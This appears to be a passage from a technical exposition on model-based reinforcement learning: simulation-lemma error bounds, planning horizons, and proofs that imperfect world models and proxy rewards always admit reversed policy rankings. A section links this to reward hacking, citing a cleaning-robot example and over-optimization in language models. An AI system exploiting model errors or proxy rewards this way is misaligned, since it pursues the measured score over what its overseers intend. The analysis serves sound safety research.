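Later papers usually measure the model's error by misplaced probability. If the real system goes to state A or B with equal probability and the model predicts 60 and 40 percent, the model misplaces 0.1. Let δ be the largest such share over all states and actions. Suppose also that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model has them exactly right. With a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It is also the largest possible return. The lemma then becomes

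|predicted return − actual return| ≤ h(h − 1)δ

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect all the later rewards. Errors in the rewards add up only in proportion to the horizon. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for models that predict compressed states, under smoothness assumptions.

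For h = 100 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows an error of 99 when the largest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that it overcounts, because the usual proof lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step even after the total exceeds 100 percent. They instead tracked how much the predicted and real distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap, so after 100 steps at least 37 percent remains in this example. Their bound is

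B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

or about 50 in the example. Nobody can improve it using only h and δ, because some models reach it exactly. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever, but the model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of breaking down for good. The actual return is 100 and the predicted return is about 50.

The lemma compares two returns of the same policy, but it also limits what an engineer can lose by optimizing in the model. Let a be the policy with the highest predicted return and b the truly best one. Then

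actual(b) ≤ predicted(b) + B ≤ predicted(a) + B ≤ actual(a) + 2B

so the optimized policy falls short of the best by at most 2B. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a program that picks one of several candidates. If the best candidate's true lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest prediction error, the program picks the right one.

### Accuracy at every state and action

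The lemma needs a model that is accurate everywhere, including at states and actions that nobody has tried. If a model is perfect for 9,999 of 10,000 state-action pairs, but for the remaining pair predicts a rewarding state when the real machine would break, δ is 1. For h = 100 the bound is then 99, which rules out almost nothing.

Kearns and Singh did not assume that a learner could get such a model at the start. Their algorithm calls a state "known" once it has tried every action there often enough. The required number of visits grows with the fourth power of the number of states. The algorithm then plans in a model that replaces all other states with a single artificial one, which gives no reward and which the machine can't leave. A controller optimized in this model can't exploit false predictions about unfamiliar states. MOReL, the offline method that ends a rollout with a penalty where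 an ensemble disagrees, works similarly.

Such caution could stop learning, as it did in the control problems Wittenmark described. Kearns and Singh prevented this with a second calculation, in which only the artificial state gives a reward. They proved that one of the two calculations must be useful, because either some policy in the known part comes within a chosen amount α of the best possible return, or some policy reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability greater than α/G. With α = 1 and G = 100, that probability is above 1 percent. The algorithm therefore either performs well or collects new data at a guaranteed rate.

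Other versions of the lemma replace the worst error with an average. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the average covers the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. An engineer can find these states and actions by running the policy in the model, but needs the real system to measure the errors at them. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the average error on the recorded data, which an engineer can estimate. This version needs a second term, which measures how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Collecting more data with the old policy reduces the first term but not the second.

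Recent experiments fit this picture. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for testing world models, reports that prediction error correlated poorly with planning success and that unfamiliar inputs seemed to cause most failures. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that a plan can exploit rare errors without leaving the training distribution.

### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

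The bound also shrinks when h is smaller, which suggests planning less far ahead than the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out when this pays. They distinguish the task's own horizon, written h\* here, from the planning horizon h, which the engineer can choose. For rewards of at most 1, they proved that with probability at least 1 − p the loss compared with the best policy is at most

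(h\* − h) + 2h² · √( log(2 · S · A · P / p) / (2n) )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of recorded samples for each state-action pair. P is the number of policies that are optimal at the planning horizon for at least one set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from model errors, which rises with the planning horizon and falls with more data.

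P connects the result to overfitting. If the planner considers only the immediate reward, the transition probabilities don't matter and only one policy can be optimal (barring ties). As the horizon grows, more policies can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal once the horizon is long enough. The optimizer's curse grows with the number of candidates, so a longer horizon makes overfitting more likely.

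Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a task horizon of 100 steps. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 short runs with random actions. As the planning horizon grew, the return in the fitted model kept improving, while the return on the true problem improved and then declined. The best planning discount factor increased with the amount of data, but averaged no more than about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly three steps.

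Random problems favor short horizons because each action can lead to any of five states, so the action's influence soon fades. A three-step horizon would be useless for parking a truck from a distance. To choose the horizon, Jiang and colleagues split the records into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them and scored the policy in a model fitted to the third. This came close to the best fixed horizon for every amount of data, without any new trials. The method worked on records of random actions from random starting states, but testing on held-out records doesn't protect against distribution shift.

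Shortening the rollouts differs from shortening the planning horizon, and it can do harm even when the model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simple task with exact dynamics, in which rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30 made the value estimates explode. Some states appeared only at the end of a rollout, so the critic never learned what follows them, but its estimates for them still fed into the values of earlier states. Correcting the estimates at only those states solved the problem.

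### Two models that rank policies differently

Bounds like these concern the size of a model's errors, but an optimizer uses the model only to compare policies. If two policies actually return 1 and 2, a model that predicts 10 and 20 is badly wrong but still leads the optimizer to the better policy. Much smaller errors can lead it to the worse one, as when the model predicts returns of 1.00 and 1.01 and the actual returns are 1.01 and 1.00.

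*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by order alone. Two transition models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two models. Usually one of them is the real system and the other is the learned model. In the earlier example with one action, u = 0.5 and u = 1 form such a reversed pair.

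An error that is the same for every action can still reverse the ranking of two actions if it shifts the predicted states. If the goal is at 10 and the model places the result of each action 2 units too far, it will rank an action that actually ends at 8 above one that ends at 10. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) reports that such a shared shift made up 43 to 79 percent of a model's error on tasks that involved pushing objects of various shapes. Subtracting the model's average recent error from all its predictions raised the success rate from 48.7 to 72.0 percent for a shape in the training data and from 24.7 to 40.7 percent for a new one.

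### Why reversed pairs are unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversed pairs exist for any two models unless one is trivial (it gives every policy the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). Such a pair exists in every set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all policies that differ from it slightly in any direction. Policies here can choose actions at random, so a small change to the action probabilities gives a slightly different policy.

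The proof compares the gradients of the actual and predicted returns. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, and at the current policy the gradient of the actual return is (1, 0) and that of the predicted return is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. A small move in the direction (1, −1) changes the actual return at a rate of 1 and the predicted return at a rate of 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37. A policy slightly ahead in this direction therefore has a higher actual return but a lower predicted return than one slightly behind, so the two form a reversed pair. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients are not exactly aligned.

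That leaves the case in which the gradients point the same way throughout the region. Any policy change that keeps the actual return constant then keeps the predicted return constant, and any change that raises one raises the other. The predicted return is therefore an increasing function of the actual return, so the policies have the same order under both models. This ordering also holds outside the region. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere. The models would therefore be equivalent if the gradients were aligned throughout even one small region.

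Restricting the policies doesn't help much, because the theorem still applies if the engineer considers only almost optimal policies or only almost deterministic ones. By the same argument, every neighborhood of the current policy contains reversed pairs. Keeping a controller close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does for language models, can make the reversals small but can't remove them.

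The condition is far stricter than learning requires. Jordan and Rumelhart required only that the two gradients be less than 90 degrees apart, and the gradients in the example are. A controller that follows the predicted gradient therefore improves in reality, even though there is a reversed pair nearby.

An engineer who only has to choose among a few finished controllers may avoid reversals completely. If the actual returns of any two controllers differ by more than 2B, a model with errors of at most B ranks them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to a more general guarantee for finite sets of policies. The task has three policies, one that earns a reward at every step, one that never earns any, and one in between. Every possible model ranks them in this order, so there is no pair of models that rank the policies differently without being exploitable.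 But there is no exploitable pair either, so the lack of a general guarantee is less worrying than it sounds.

### Recasting exploitation as reward hacking

The definition adapts one for reward functions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, the reverse of what the owner wants. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible, although the robot may still ignore the kitchen.

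Skalse and colleagues had already proved that hacking is unavoidable on sets with an open region, but their proof does not carry over to models. A policy's return is

J = Σ reward(s, a) · visits(s, a)

where visits(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Changing the reward changes J in a simple, linear way. Changing the model changes the visits, which depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way. The newer proof avoids this difficulty by working with the returns as functions of the policy, and it covers both cases.

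Every case of exploitation can also be turned into a case of hacking. Suppose π is better in reality and π′ looks better in the model. Keep the real system and replace the reward with a false one:

false reward(s, a) = visits of π′ − visits of π

Suppose π takes one action 3 times and another once, while π′ takes the first once and the second 3 times. Only the first action earns a real reward of 1, so π gets 3 and π′ gets 1. The false reward is −2 for the first action and 2 for the second, so π gets −4 and π′ gets 4. The false reward therefore reverses the order of these two policies, as the wrong model did. But it reproduces only this reversal, not the model's whole ranking, so a remedy for one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

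The opposite conversion can fail. If the real reward is 1 for pressing button A in any state, and the false reward is 1 for pressing button B, the two are hackable. But no error in predicting the next state could make pressing B seem better than pressing A, because the return depends only on which button the machine presses.

### The safe horizon

Since some reversals always exist, the useful question is how large they can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε each. In other words, one model puts π ahead by more than ε and the other puts π′ ahead by more than ε. Adding the two differences shows that this is possible only if the bound B is larger than ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the safe horizon

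H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here ε is the largest reversal the engineer will tolerate, and δ is again the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, no reversal exceeds ε.

| δ | H for ε = 0.1 | H for ε = 1 | H for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
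| 0.001 | 10.6 | 33 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model that is 100 times as accurate (δ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01) therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long, 101 steps instead of 11.

This slow growth comes partly from keeping ε fixed. A reversal of 1 is about 9 percent of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1 percent at 101. If the engineer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10 percent of the largest return, then B = 0.1h and the horizon is 1 + 0.11/δ. That is about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to 1/δ.

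The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. One action never breaks it, another breaks it with probability 1 percent, and the model swaps their effects. At a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action returns 11 and always taking the risky one returns 10. The model predicts the reverse, so the reversal is 1. At a horizon of 101, the same error leads the model to rank a return of 50.5 above one of 101.

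Most errors do less harm than the bound allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with actual reversals in a task with three states and a horizon of 10. One wrong model had δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, where the bound allowed 8.79. Another was more accurate by this measure, with δ = 0.64, but had a much larger reversal of 4.35, so δ limits the damage but is a poor guide to which model is safer. A third model, with δ = 0.14, ranked the policies perfectly.

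### How far the theorems reach

A reversed pair may never matter in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative because it assumes nothing about the path an optimizer takes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy obtains less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. The over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured in language models would count under this test only after the gold score fell below the base policy's.

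The theorems about exploitation also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the machine observes its state completely. A robot with a camera satisfies neither condition. No one can measure δ for a video model either, because that would require knowing the true probabilities of the next image for every state and action.

We would learn little about such a system even from a perfect measurement of δ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) points out that measuring misplaced probability ignores how far the prediction is from the true outcome. If an arm stops at 1.000 m and the model predicts 1.001 m with certainty, all the probability is in the wrong place and δ is 1. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then two steps. Robots, including the G1 that lifted a real box, have learned useful behavior over much longer rollouts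 in video models, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of what works in practice.

Asadi and colleagues instead measure how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the real one, which is 0.001 m here. Their bound on the error over many steps has the same form as the earlier one for compounding errors, but also covers random systems. For a system with a single action, they limit the error in the return to

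γ · k · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

where Δ is the largest one-step error in distance, k is how quickly the reward changes with distance, and L is how much one step can stretch a small difference between states. With γ = 0.9, k = 1 per metre, Δ = 0.001 m and L = 1, the limit is 0.09. It grows without bound as L approaches 1.11, so it gives no guarantee for strongly unstable machines. Δ is also still the largest error over all states, which brings back the need for accuracy everywhere.

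Lobel and Parr's bound is already exact, so better analysis of the same quantities can't remove these limits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from the objective used to train the model, and proposes a minimax objective in place of ordinary fitting.
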